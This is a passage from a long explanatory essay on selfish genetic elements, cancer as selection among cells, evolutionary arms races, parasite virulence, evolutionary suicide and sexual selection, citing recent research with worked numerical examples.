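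Carriers do not always fare worse. Manser and colleagues followed mice in a barn near Zurich and found that females with one copy of the *t* haplotype lived longer than females without it.

### Populations that ran out of males

A driving X chromosome can also endanger a whole population. The fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* has one called *Sex Ratio*, or SR. It kills all the Y-bearing sperm of a male that carries it, so he fathers only daughters, and all of them inherit SR. If a daughter has one copy, half of her sons inherit it, and they too father only daughters. As SR spreads, males become scarce.

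*Polyandry prevents extinction* (2010), by Tom Price, Gregory Hurst and Nina Wedell, compared laboratory populations in which each female could mate only once with populations in which females could mate with several males, which is called polyandry. Five of the twelve single-mating populations died out for lack of males within fifteen generations, the first within nine, according to the University of Liverpool's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction?*. None of the polyandrous populations died out.

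Polyandry works against SR because a male with SR produces only half as many working sperm. This hardly matters if he is a female's only mate, but it puts him at a disadvantage when his sperm compete with another male's.

*Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?* (Price, Bretman and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar pattern in the wild, with SR rarer where females had more mates. The researchers caught females at seven sites in the United States and tested their offspring for paternity. At one site in Arizona, 52 percent had mated with more than one male, compared with 92 percent in Montana. SR reaches a frequency of 30 percent near the Mexican border and is absent in Canada. Seven sites is a small sample, and other things change with latitude, but the laboratory populations make a causal link plausible. Polyandry may also explain the shortage of *t*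 haplotypes. Their frequency in the Zurich barn fell over five and a half years, and simulations by Manser and colleagues could reproduce the fall if females mated with several males and carriers' sperm competed poorly.

### The parliament of genes

A driver that reduces its carrier's number of offspring also makes most of the carrier's other genes less likely to be passed on. A mutation elsewhere in the genome that blocks the driver can therefore spread. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that these other genes would usually prevail because they are far more numerous, and he compared them to a parliament with a common interest in stopping a small faction.

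Scott and West (2019) model this argument in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. A "distorter" gene shifts some trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters, away from what is best for the organism's reproduction, and is transmitted more often as a result. A suppressor gene blocks the distorter but lowers fitness by a fixed amount, so it spreads if it lowers fitness less than the distortion does. In one of their examples, suppression lowers fitness by 15 percent. Distorters that do less harm than this persist, while suppressors eliminate the more harmful ones, generally faster the more harm they do. Distorters also tend to evolve stronger effects, because these improve transmission, but the added harm leads to their suppression.

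If Scott and West are right, most genes most of the time spread by helping the organism reproduce. This would explain why biologists can predict animal behavior by assuming that individuals maximize their own fitness, even though selfish genetic elements are widespread. But suppression protects only reproduction, so selection would not favor suppressing a distorter that made its carriers miserable without reducing their number of offspring.

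Real suppressors do not always spread because they benefit the whole organism either. Bravo Núñez and her colleagues found one, *wtf18-2*, that restores yeast fertility as a side effect of its own spread. It arose by chance in their laboratory yeast and makes an antidote to the *wtf13* poison but no poison of its own. When a cell has one copy of each gene at matching positions, all four spores are protected, the two genes are inherited equally and fertility returns to normal. But *wtf18-2* rescues only the spores that inherit it. When the researchers paired it with an altered *wtf13* that made only poison, 96 percent of the surviving spores carried *wtf18-2*.

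Scott and West's result also leaves out drivers that only disable rival sperm, since these gain nothing by changing the organism's traits. Suppressors can still evolve against them. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 strains of fruit fly for defenses against a driver that kills sperm with a particular repeated sequence. The main defense was suppressors elsewhere in the genome, although losing the sequence would also have protected the sperm.

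The hardest cases for Leigh's argument are old drivers that still lack an effective suppressor. They suggest that a suitable mutation may not appear even when other genes would benefit from stopping a driver. The *t* haplotype is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old, and apart from some reports in laboratory mice, biologists have found almost no suppressors of it. *Ancient gene drives* describes the distribution of SR, another such driver, as stable in the United States for at least 80 years. SR occurs in a fly whose populations typically number in the hundreds of thousands, so suppressing mutations have had ample opportunity to arise. Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why suppressors evolve readily against some drivers and not others.

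### How common drive is

For decades biologists treated meiotic drive as a curiosity. Presgraves and colleagues now consider it more common and more widespread than biologists had supposed, with cases in plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals. They expect the known cases to be a small and unrepresentative sample. Drivers on the X or Y chromosome are easy to notice because they skew the sex ratio, which partly explains why researchers have identified more than twenty of them in *Drosophila* but only one on any other chromosome. Weak drivers and those silenced by a suppressor are easy to miss. A driver that has spread to every member of a species causes no observable bias, because no alternative version remains. Biologists often discover such hidden drivers only when they cross two populations and the offspring inherit a driver without its suppressor.

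Drive can therefore be common in a genome's history and still do little harm at any given time. How much harm it does overall is unknown, and the evidence in humans is especially thin. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes a systematic review which concluded that most reports of biased inheritance in people are preliminary or conflicting.

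Selfish genetic elements also depend on sex between unrelated individuals. Sex carries a driver or transposable element into new family lines, where it can spread even while weakening them. In an asexual species, the element stays in the line where it arose, and lines without it tend to outcompete that line. Ågren and Clark therefore expect asexual and self-fertilizing species to carry fewer such elements, although self-fertilization can also weaken the selection that removes them.

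## Cells that multiply at the body's expense

Most of a body's cells divide without meiosis, and each division copies all of a cell's genes together. A new mutation can therefore spread through a tissue by making its cell divide faster or survive longer than the cells around it, and the best-known result is cancer.

Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025) show in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* that cells meet the usual conditions for natural selection. Cells differ because copying errors, sunlight and other influences alter their DNA. Daughter cells inherit these changes, and a few affect how well a cell survives and divides. People can avoid only some of the causes of these changes. Ultraviolet light accounts for more than 80 percent of the mutational causes of melanoma, but processes inside the body account for more than 95 percent of the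 mutational causes of glioma, a brain cancer.

### From a mutation to a tumor

Most cancers arise in epithelia, the sheets of cells that form the skin's surface and line the organs. The lining of the intestine contains tiny pits called crypts, each with its own small set of stem cells. These produce the crypt's other cells, which mature and leave the tissue within days. A mutation in a stem cell can therefore last longer than one in a maturing cell, which usually disappears when the cell leaves.

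Selection at this stage favors mutations that make a stem cell leave more stem cells. Normally each division leaves one stem cell on average, which keeps the number constant. If a mutation raised the average to 1.01 and the cells divided once a week, a single mutant would have an average of about 31,000 stem cells among its descendants after twenty years, given enough room. A crypt doesn't have enough room. The mutant's descendants may replace the other stem cells in the crypt, but they have no obvious way into the next one. John Cairns pointed out in 1975 that this layout is a defense against tumors. Laplane and colleagues suggest that some tumors get around it when mutations cause whole crypts to divide, which would explain why a benign growth in the colon looks like a mass of crypts.

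Whether a mutation helps a cell depends on the mutations it already has. The gene *TP53* makes badly damaged cells self-destruct. While it works, many mutations are fatal to the cell that acquires them. Once a mutation disables *TP53*, the cell's descendants can survive with broken and rearranged chromosomes, so they produce many more variants.

As a tumor grows, its cells run short of oxygen and nutrients, and immune cells attack them. Selection now favors cells that escape the attack or attract new blood vessels. But a blood vessel feeds every cell nearby, including those that did nothing to attract it. Thomas, DeGregori and colleagues (2024) point out in *A new perspective on tumor progression* that a cell that stops making the signals that attract vessels saves resources and multiplies faster, like the non-helpers described earlier. As its descendants become more common, the whole cluster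 can eventually run short of blood.

### Spread and drug resistance

Most cells that leave a tumor die without founding another, so a cell often does worse by migrating than by staying. To found a new tumor, it must survive the journey and grow in unfamiliar tissue. Laplane and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which Fidler and Kripke injected melanoma cells into mice, grew new cell lines from the secondary tumors, and injected those into other mice. The lines differed in how readily they spread, and the differences were heritable. It is less clear whether selection also acts on secondary tumors, or metastases, as units. That would require metastases to seed further metastases that resemble them, perhaps for many generations, and small metastases are very hard to observe.

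Treatment changes which cells are fittest. A drug may kill nearly all of a tumor, but any resistant cells then have the space and nutrients to themselves. Resistance to the leukemia drug imatinib can come from a single mutation in the protein it blocks, while resistance to methotrexate can come from extra copies of the gene for the enzyme it blocks. Tumors often carry such copies on loose circles of DNA. Because these circles lack centromeres, they go to daughter cells at random, and some cells quickly acquire many. One survey found these circles in 17 percent of nearly 15,000 tumor samples.

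Doctors can also use competition between cells against the tumor. In adaptive therapy, which researchers have tried in advanced prostate cancer, doctors adjust the drug to keep the tumor stable instead of trying to destroy it. Resistance tends to put a cell at a disadvantage, so surviving drug-sensitive cells can hold back the resistant ones. Thomas and colleagues say this approach has shown potential to keep the treatment working and improve survival.

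### How much selection explains

Huang, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) make the most forceful recent attack on this account in *The end of the genetic paradigm of cancer*. They point out that some cancers have no consistent set of mutations, while healthy tissue contains many mutations that supposedly cause cancer. In Barrett's esophagus, an abnormal lining of the gullet, such mutations are abundant, yet only about 1 percent of cases progress to cancer. A tumor typically contains thousands of distinct clones, though selection should let the fittest take over. Some cells survive drugs by entering a reversible "persister" state that involves no mutation. Huang and colleagues instead look for the origin of cancer in disturbed gene regulation and tissue organization.

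Much of this evidence counts against mutation as the sole cause of cancer, but not against selection. Selection doesn't need inheritance through DNA, and Huang and colleagues themselves say that persister states last for several cell generations and that selection can act on them. The coexistence of many clones is a stronger objection to selection, because chance alone can make some clones large. Evidence that treatment can induce resistance in a cell is another, because this process involves no selection among variants. Even so, Huang and colleagues accept that simple Darwinian evolution probably explains resistance to highly targeted drugs.

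Thomas and colleagues make the narrower criticism that competition among tumors cannot explain why one grows for years and another regresses, because whole tumors do not normally reproduce. They think the difference depends on the mix and arrangement of a tumor's cells, since some combinations persist and others collapse. In a later paper, *Exploring tumorigenesis as a process of phenotypic state-space exploration and selective funneling*, Thomas, Wong and colleagues (2026) say that this filtering works alongside selection among cells. They add that the idea is useful only if it predicts something that cannot be predicted from the makeup of the clones.

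Clones that spread through healthy tissue can even protect the body. In the esophagus, the skin and the lining of the womb, 30 to 50 percent of cells often carry mutations that helped their lineage expand. Mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* cause large clones to grow in the esophagus but seem to make cancer less likely. Laplane and colleagues also cite experiments in which non-malignant mutant cells outcompeted malignant ones. The *NOTCH1* clones would have spread just as well, though, if they had made cancer more likely.

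### Why the winning lineage usually dies

Faster-dividing cells become more common in a tumor while the host lives, even if their growth eventually kills the host and every cell in it. Slower-dividing cells gain nothing from their restraint, because they die with the host too. Selection could favor restraint only if tumors seeded new tumors in other bodies, and those in longer-lived hosts seeded more. Ordinary cancers never spread this way, and a child doesn't inherit its parents' tumors because it starts from a single fertilized egg, so each cancer has to evolve from the beginning.

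A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading as living cells from one animal to another. *Variation in natural infection outcomes and cancer cell release from soft-shell clams* counts one lineage in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and at least ten in clams and other bivalves. To spread, the cells need a route between bodies and a way to avoid rejection by the new host's immune system.

The dog cancer spreads during mating. It began in a single dog, roughly 4,000 to 8,500 years ago according to *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, or about 11,000 years ago according to *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* reports that its cells now live in dogs in at least 90 countries. The cells have taken up mitochondria from a host at least five times. The tumors typically grow for months, then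 stop or shrink. They seldom kill, except in puppies and dogs with weak immune systems.

The devil cancers are far deadlier. Both began in Schwann cells, which insulate nerves, and devils pass them on by biting one another's faces. *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first, discovered in 1996, kills almost every animal that catches it and has reduced local populations by an average of 77 percent. Early models predicted extinction, but Storfer and colleagues now consider it unlikely, partly because many infected females live long enough to breed again and partly because the devils are evolving resistance. In one recent model, devils survived for fifty generations in 77 percent of simulations. Genetic evidence also suggests that each case once led to about 3.5 others and now leads to about one. Critics found that this estimate relied on too high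 a mutation rate, but a reanalysis that addressed the criticism found much the same decline.

Killing the host now limits the cancer's spread, because a dead devil can't pass it on by biting. But faster-growing cancer cells can still outcompete slower ones inside a host. In laboratory dishes, the second devil cancer grows twice as fast as the first and displaces it even when it starts with only 30 percent of the cells. Biologists are still testing whether this happens in the wild.

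### Selection among sperm-producing cells

Cells in the testis don't need to escape this way, because their descendants include sperm. Sperm come from stem cells that line several hundred long, coiled tubes. If a mutation makes one of these stem cells produce more stem cells, the mutant cells spread along the tube, and a growing share of the man's sperm carries the mutation. Any child conceived from one of these sperm has the mutation in every cell.

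*Selfish mutations dysregulating RAS-MAPK signaling are pervasive in aged human testes* (Maher, Ralph and colleagues, 2018) reports a direct search for these clones. The researchers cut testes from five men, mostly elderly, into 276 small pieces and found 61 different mutations, often in neighboring pieces, as one would expect if a clone had grown along a tube. About 80 percent of the mutations were already linked to cancer or developmental disorders. The disorders that arise this way include achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, and Apert syndrome, in which the bones of the skull fuse too early. Some of the mutations occur in children up to a thousand times more often than the normal mutation rate predicts.

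That rate is about 1.2 in 100 million per DNA letter per generation, so a thousandfold increase means a particular mutation appears in roughly one of every 80,000 births. Even if no affected child has children, the disorder will recur at the same frequency because new mutations arise in each generation of fathers. Biased transmission replaces the copies that selection removes, as it does with the lethal driver.

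In *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline*, Neville, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured the effect across nearly all human genes. They studied 81 semen samples from men aged 24 to 75, using a method that makes very few errors because it reads both strands of each DNA molecule. Sperm gained about 1.67 single-letter mutations per year of a man's age. To detect selection, the researchers compared mutations that change a protein with mutations that don't. Protein-changing mutations were 7 percent more common than expected by chance, which implies that about one in fifteen of them had given a stem cell an advantage.

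The study found 40 genes in which mutations were under positive selection, 31 of them not previously known. Most are linked to developmental disorders or to a high risk of cancer in children. Mutation alone should put a known or likely disease-causing mutation in 0.73 percent of sperm at age 30 and 1.6 percent at age 70, but the observed figures were 2 and 4.5 percent. Selection among stem cells appears to increase such mutations two- to threefold. Among men over 50, 3 to 5 percent of sperm carry one. The known genes explain only about half of the excess, so others probably remain to be found.

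Here the cells' success directly causes illness in children, though the number of sick children is harder to estimate than the number of affected sperm. Most fathers are younger than the men in the study, who averaged 53, and many of the mutations may prevent fertilization or end the pregnancy. Selection among people then removes many of the mutations that remain. Of the 31 genes in which disabling mutations were unusually common in sperm, 27 had fewer such mutations than expected in a database of about 126,000 people. In the other four, these mutations were also more common than expected in the population, apparently because the testis produces them faster than selection removes them.

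### The body's defenses

Selection among organisms has built strong defenses against cancer. Genes called tumor suppressors stop cells from dividing when they shouldn't, *TP53* and its partners make damaged cells kill themselves, and the immune system destroys many abnormal cells that remain. Laplane and colleagues note that many tumor suppressors date from the origin of multicellular life.

These defenses can interfere with healing, because healing a wound requires cells to divide and blood vessels to grow, and tumors exploit the same processes. Some evidence suggests that *TP53* variants that raise cancer risk also raise fertility, and the same may be true of the *BRCA* mutations that cause breast and ovarian cancer. If so, selection can preserve a variant that gives some of its carriers cancer.

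The body's defenses against cancer also weaken with age. Selection does little to spread a mutation that prevents a fatal cancer at 75, because it saves few or none of a person's future children, while one that prevents the same cancer at 20 saves nearly all of them. The same reasoning underlies the general theory of aging. Selection weakens gradually with age because parents and grandparents help their descendants survive. Some people still develop cancer early, including 5.9 percent of women and 3.5 percent of men in the United States before age 50, according to figures for 2017 to 2019. A painful cancer at 75 may be as bad for the patient as one at 20, even though it reduces fitness far less.

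### Peto's paradox

If every cell has some chance of becoming cancerous, large animals should get much more cancer than small ones. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, illustrates this with a chance of one in a million per cell. An animal with *C* cells then gets cancer with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*C*,

which is 1 percent for 10,000 cells and 95 percent for three million. The epidemiologist Richard Peto observed in the 1970s that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet do not get vastly more cancer.

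*No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 263 species, found that larger ones get more cancer, and concluded that the paradox was false. But Simons calculates that in their data the share of animals with cancer rises only from about 2.5 to 7 percent while body mass increases about 3,000-fold. *Paradoxical indeed* (Compton, Vincze and colleagues, 2025) replies that Peto's paradox was always about why the increase is so small.

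Butler and colleagues also reported less cancer in birds and mammals whose body size had evolved quickly, and took this as a sign of better defenses. In *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the data with a different model and found no such link. Both sides still agree that large animals get far less cancer than their size would suggest, and that they must have evolved better protection.

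Biologists have found some of that protection. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, which make their damaged cells more likely to self-destruct. *Insights into a long life without cancer* (Paniagua and Joyce, 2026) explains that bowhead whales are unusually good at repairing DNA. *From mice to humans* describes a comparison of 16 mammals, which found that long-lived species gain fewer mutations per year, so different species end their lives with similar totals.

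Within a species, larger individuals do get more cancer. Taller people have higher rates than shorter people. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that in dogs, cancer is the only cause of death studied so far that becomes more common as breeds get heavier. The greater number of cells in larger bodies may be enough to explain this. The adaptive lag hypothesis adds that breeders made some dogs very large too quickly for better defenses to evolve.

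## Arms races and competition that leave everyone worse off

A large body takes years of food to build, and its extra cells add to the risk of cancer. Selection can favor size anyway if larger individuals beat smaller ones to food, light or space. Once all of them are large, none has an advantage, but they all still need the extra food and face the higher cancer risk. In such a contest, which biologists call an arms race, each side's improvement forces the other to use more resources, with little or no lasting gain to either. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, compare it to an audience in which the front rows stand up to see better. Everyone behind has to stand too, and nobody ends up with a better view than before.

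### The height of a forest

A tree needs height mainly because other trees would otherwise shade it. If every tree in a forest were half as tall, they would catch the same total sunlight and have more energy left for seeds.

Suppose that a tree as tall as its neighbors catches enough light to make 100 seeds a year. Each meter above the neighbors brings enough light for 4 more seeds, and each meter below them loses 4. A trunk of height *h* uses up energy worth 0.1*h*² seeds, which rises faster than height because taller trunks must also be thicker. In a forest of height *H*, the tree then makes

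100 + 4(*h* − *H*) − 0.1*h*² seeds.

| Height of the forest | Seeds of an ordinary tree | Seeds of a mutant one meter taller |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 97.5 | 100.4 |
| 10 m | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| 15 m | 77.5 | 78.4 |
| 20 m | 60.0 | 59.9 |

In the 5-meter forest, a 6-meter mutant makes more seeds than its neighbors, so its descendants take over. But once all the trees are 6 meters tall, each makes only 96.4 seeds, down from 97.5 before the mutant appeared. This repeats until the trees reach 20 meters, when growing another meter would reduce a tree's seed production more than the extra light would increase it. Richard Dawkins imagined trees avoiding this by agreeing to stay short, and *Wheat and rice fields are "forests of friendship"* quotes his name for the result, the "Forest of Friendship." Trees can't make such an agreement, and if a forest happened to be short, selection would favor the first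 tree to outgrow it.

These trees would be worse off if trunks took fewer resources to grow. If a trunk took half as much, 0.05*h², the forest would grow to 40 meters and each tree would make only 20 seeds. Iwasa, Cohen and Leon (1985), in *Tree height and crown shape, as results of competitive games*, likewise found that forests settle at a greater height when growing tall takes fewer resources, and also when the trees are denser.

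The University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants* describes a model by the ecologist Caroline Farrior in which successively taller trees invade until the trees make no seeds. If growing a trunk *h* meters tall reduced a tree's seeds from 100 by only 0.04*h*², this would happen at 50 meters. In a second version, each tree partly controls its own patch of light, so some of the light that its higher leaves catch would have reached its own lower leaves anyway. Growing taller than the neighbors then brings only half the benefit, so the trees in the example would stop at 25 meters and still make 75 seeds.

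Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, regard the vertical structure of the world's vegetation as the inefficient result of arms races for light. The evidence is mostly theoretical, since there is no forest of cooperating trees to compare with a real one. The waste comes from growing trunks to compete for light, not from competition itself. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko point out that if one plant took all of another's light and grew as much as the two would have grown together, nothing would be lost.

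### Roots and harvests

Plants also compete below ground, where researchers can compare plants that share soil with plants that grow alone. A new root in shared soil takes up some nutrients that a neighbor would otherwise have absorbed, so it can benefit the plant that grows it even if it adds little to what the two plants absorb together. *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition* (Gersani, Brown and colleagues, 2001) models this, and *Root tragedy of the commons* (Cabal, 2022) reconstructs the model with numbers. In the reconstruction, a plant with a plot to itself does best with about 2.6 units of root. If two plants share a plot twice the size, each grows 3.0 units, and if ten share a plot ten times the size, each grows 3.4. After subtracting the resources used to grow and maintain roots, each plant that shares soil ends up with less than it would have alone.

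Both papers' titles refer to Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay about herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds a cow gets all the profit from it, but all the herders share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

Gersani and colleagues tested the model on soybeans in a greenhouse. Some plants grew alone, and others grew in pairs that shared twice as much soil and nutrients. The sharing plants grew 85 percent more root mass, but the plants that grew alone produced 30 percent more seed by weight. The solitary plants had more pods (8.7 each, compared with 7.7), more seeds per pod and heavier seeds. Total plant mass didn't differ, so the sharing plants had apparently grown extra roots in place of some seed.

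In *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition*, Semchenko, Hutchings and John object that such experiments change the volume of soil as well as the presence of a neighbor. A sharing plant can spread its roots through twice as much soil, and a small pot can restrict root growth. Cabal defends the design, arguing that soil and nutrients per plant were equal, so the solitary plants show what root density makes the best use of the soil. This is a good reason to think the pairs used their soil inefficiently, but the larger pot may still be part of the cause.

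Cabal also cites a soybean experiment in which a mesh kept neighbors' roots apart but let dissolved substances through. The plants did not react to each other. Soybeans therefore seem to respond to soil depletion rather than to the neighbor itself, and plants can compete in this way without detecting a competitor.

Crop breeding offers evidence on a much larger scale. For most of agricultural history, farmers measured yield as seeds harvested per seed sown. According to *Symmetric response to competition in binary mixtures of cultivars*, this measure favored tall, branching plants that outcompeted their neighbors. When land became scarcer, farmers began to measure the weight of grain per area, which favors plants that leave room for others.

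In the mid-twentieth century, breeders introduced genes for short stems into wheat and rice, an important part of the Green Revolution. *Increasing plant group productivity through latent genetic variation for cooperation* reports that, together with better farm management, this roughly doubled the potential yield within a few plant generations. The shorter plants put less growth into competing with their neighbors and more into grain. It is uncertain how much of the doubling came from reduced competition rather than better management. Plants also seem to compete underground, and breeding may not have ended that. *Biomass Allocation Responses to Root Interactions in Wheat Cultivars* found that a modern wheat still grew extra roots in response to its neighbors, though fewer than an old variety did.

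Short wheat depends on the farmer, who sows only short plants and removes tall weeds. Breeders can undo their own work by picking the most impressive individual plants from a crowded field. *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency* explains that these plants are the best at taking resources from others, and recommends choosing among whole groups instead.

### Arms races between species

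When cheetahs become faster, selection favors faster gazelles, which then favors still faster cheetahs. If both become 10 percent faster, the cheetahs may catch about as many gazelles as before, but both species have to feed bigger muscles.

The two sides of an arms race often have unequal stakes. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), call this the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox loses its life, while a fox that loses only misses its dinner. Selection for speed is therefore stronger on rabbits, which may evolve faster as a result. The same reasoning helps explain why many birds still raise the chicks of cuckoos, which lay their eggs in other birds' nests. A cuckoo chick that fails to deceive its hosts dies, but deceived hosts may breed again.

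In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen argued that the fossil record shows evidence of such races. The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* explains that he examined how long some 25,000 taxonomic groups had lasted and concluded that extinction rates stay constant over very long periods. A group that had already survived for fifty million years was about as likely to die out in the next million as a new one. This suggests that a group's adaptations did not make it safer over time. Van Valen proposed that this was because every species lives among other species that are also adapting. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

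A constant extinction rate doesn't prove that competition between species is responsible. Volcanic eruptions and shifts in climate would produce the same pattern if they killed old and young groups alike.

Even when neither side gets ahead, an arms race can produce impressive abilities. A modern gazelle could probably outrun any predator its distant ancestors faced. Without arms races, Dawkins writes in *There Is Grandeur in This View of Life*, there would be "no nervous systems capable of seeing anything at all." This is plausible for eyes and ears, which help animals find prey and avoid predators. It may also be true of intelligence, though that is harder to test. Outsiders can benefit too, as owls and carpenters do from tree trunks. These examples fairly support some optimism about competition, but they are evidence that arms races create abilities, which is different from improving wellbeing,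 since animals that can see can usually also feel pain.

### Why parasites need not become mild

According to the biology text *Frozen Evolution*, selection mostly reduces the harm a parasite does, but only to an optimal level. This is the level at which the parasite spreads best, and it can be deadly, even though people often expect parasites to become harmless over time because a parasite that kills its host loses its home.

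A parasite that multiplies faster usually infects more new hosts per day but may also shorten its host's life. Suppose a mild strain infects one new host every ten days and its host lives for 100 days, so it causes ten new infections. A harsher strain infects three every ten days and kills its host after 50 days, causing fifteen. The harshest infects five every ten days but kills its host after only 20 days, causing ten. If each host carries one strain, the middle strain spreads best, although its hosts live half as long as those with the mild strain.

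If two strains share a host, the host's remaining life becomes a common resource, like the herders' pasture. When the two harsher strains infect the same host, it dies after about 20 days. By then the middle strain has infected six new hosts and the harshest has infected ten. The middle strain gains nothing from being milder because the other strain kills the host anyway.

Rankin, Bargum and Kokko list studies of malaria and other parasites in which infection with several strains harms the host more. They also give exceptions. In some tapeworms, the small size of the host limits the competition. Some parasites do harm only by cooperating, for example by building a structure that makes them more dangerous. A mixture of strains can disrupt this cooperation and leave the host better off.

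### Evolutionary suicide

Biologists have found models in which natural selection destroys an entire population, although Darwin wrote in 1859 that it "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself." Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, define evolutionary suicide as a process in which a viable population adapts in such a way that it can no longer persist.

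Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give an example with consumers that eat a living resource, such as predators and their prey. The resource can't sustain itself below a certain density, perhaps because its members then fail to find mates. A type of consumer that harvests with intensity *s* grows at the rate

*r* = *esN* − *m* − *kC*.

*N* is the density of the resource and *e* is the efficiency with which consumers turn it into offspring. Consumers die at rate *m* + *kC*, where *C* is their density and *k* is the effect of crowding. All consumers in the same place face the same *N* and *C*, so the type with the largest *s* always grows fastest, however scarce the resource becomes. Harvesting therefore intensifies over the generations.

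The population survives this for a long time. At each level of harvesting, there is a stable state in which consumers and resource can coexist, and an unstable state that marks the threshold for collapse. As harvesting intensifies, the two states move closer together until they merge. Any further increase then wipes out both consumers and resource.

Gyllenberg and Parvinen report that evolutionary suicide requires such an abrupt end. Trees show why a gradual decline would tend to stop. If tall trees made so few seeds that the forest thinned out, they would no longer shade one another, and shorter trees with more seeds would take over.

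When Parvinen and Dieckmann removed the effect of crowding by setting *k* to zero, selection maximized *s*. The numbers of consumers and resource then swung more and more widely until both died out, although earlier work had given the impression that populations were safe when selection maximizes some quantity.

The best experimental evidence comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority become tough spores that can survive the famine, and most of the rest die. Some mutants, called cheaters, make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. Like the non-helpers in the earlier example, they spread at the expense of the cells they depend on. In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported that cheaters could drive whole laboratory populations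 extinct. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that later experiments have repeatedly shown cheaters spreading quickly, sometimes with large population crashes or extinctions.

Collapse is not inevitable even in the laboratory. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* describes a strain named Phoenix, which evolved from a cheater after cheaters had caused a crash. A single-letter change in its DNA restored its ability to make spores. In another experiment, described in *The Limits of Our Explanation*, a cooperative strain evolved during long exposure to cheaters and suppressed them, probably with a toxin.

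The evidence from nature is much weaker. *Can adaptation lead to extinction?* (López-Sepulcre and Rankin, 2005) reported that evolutionary suicide remained untested empirically, because it is hard to follow an adaptation and to establish exactly what caused an extinction, though three then-recent studies suggested that it may occur. The Irish elk, an extinct deer with enormous antlers, is often given as an example, but *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion* (Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues, 2007) calls the role of the antlers in its extinction "far from certain." The Cape honey bee is a clearer case of collapse, though of colonies rather than a species. Some workers stop helping their colony and lay their own eggs, and the colony fails when too few workers remain.

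Biologists may also miss cases because the populations have died out. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko therefore consider it an open question how often contests end in extinction.

### What stops most contests

Most contests stop earlier, as the trees do at 20 meters, because the disadvantages to the individual catch up with the benefit. The benefit often shrinks too. A bird that doubles its territory may not be able to fly far enough to collect all the extra food. And if fighting reduces a population's numbers, the survivors have fewer rivals and more empty space, so they gain less from fighting. Some bacteria that kill competitors with toxins make less toxin when few other bacteria are around.

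Competition between species can also remove the most wasteful ones. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues modeled a species whose members evolve to spend about 9 percent of their effort on fighting one another. This fighting only slightly reduces the species' numbers when it lives alone, but the species dies out when it shares its habitat with a similar one that doesn't fight. They then simulated many species that differed in how much their members could gain from such conflict. Extinctions roughly halved the typical potential gain when each species lived alone, and halved it again when the species competed.

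This process favors restraint only if the wasteful competition is among members of the same species, as with fights over nesting sites. Trees of different species shade one another, so a species that stayed short to save energy would lose its light to a taller one.

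## Mate choice, runaway selection and harm between the sexes

Many contests within a species are over mates. Darwin used the term sexual selection for the advantage that some individuals have over others of the same sex in reproducing, and he used it to explain traits that seem bad for survival, such as the peacock's train. The train could spread despite the danger if peahens preferred it. But Darwin took that preference for granted, as *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) points out. Ronald Fisher later proposed how the preference itself could evolve.

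### Fisher's runaway process

Suppose some females of a bird species prefer males with long tails, and both the preference and tail length are partly heritable. Their chicks tend to inherit genes for long tails from their fathers and genes for the preference from their mothers. Chicks of both sexes therefore often carry both sets of genes, though only sons grow the long tails and only daughters act on the preference. After some generations, the two sets of genes occur together more often than they would by chance.

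Long-tailed males have more offspring because some females seek them out. Since these males also tend to carry genes for the preference, the preference becomes more common. This gives long tails a larger advantage, which spreads the preference further. The preference doesn't have to help a female survive or lay more eggs, because she benefits from having attractive sons. Tails stop evolving to be longer when a longer one reduces a male's survival as much as it increases his matings.

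In 1981 the biologist Russell Lande turned this argument into a mathematical model. Let *z̄* be the average tail length, *θ* the length that is best for survival, and *ȳ* the average strength of the females' preference for longer tails. In simplified form, the changes in one generation are

Δ*z̄* = ½*G*[*ȳ* − *c*(*z̄* − *θ*)]

Δ*ȳ* = ½*B*[*ȳ* − *c*(*z̄* − *θ*)].

The bracket is the net advantage of a slightly longer tail. It equals the matings gained, *ȳ*, minus the survival lost, which grows with the distance from *θ* at a rate *c*. *G* is the genetic variance in tail length, and *B* is the genetic covariance between tail length and preference, which measures how strongly genes for longer tails tend to occur in the same individuals as genes for preferring them. The ½ appears because selection acts only on males. The second equation has no term for direct selection on preference because females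 in this model lay the same number of eggs whichever male they choose.

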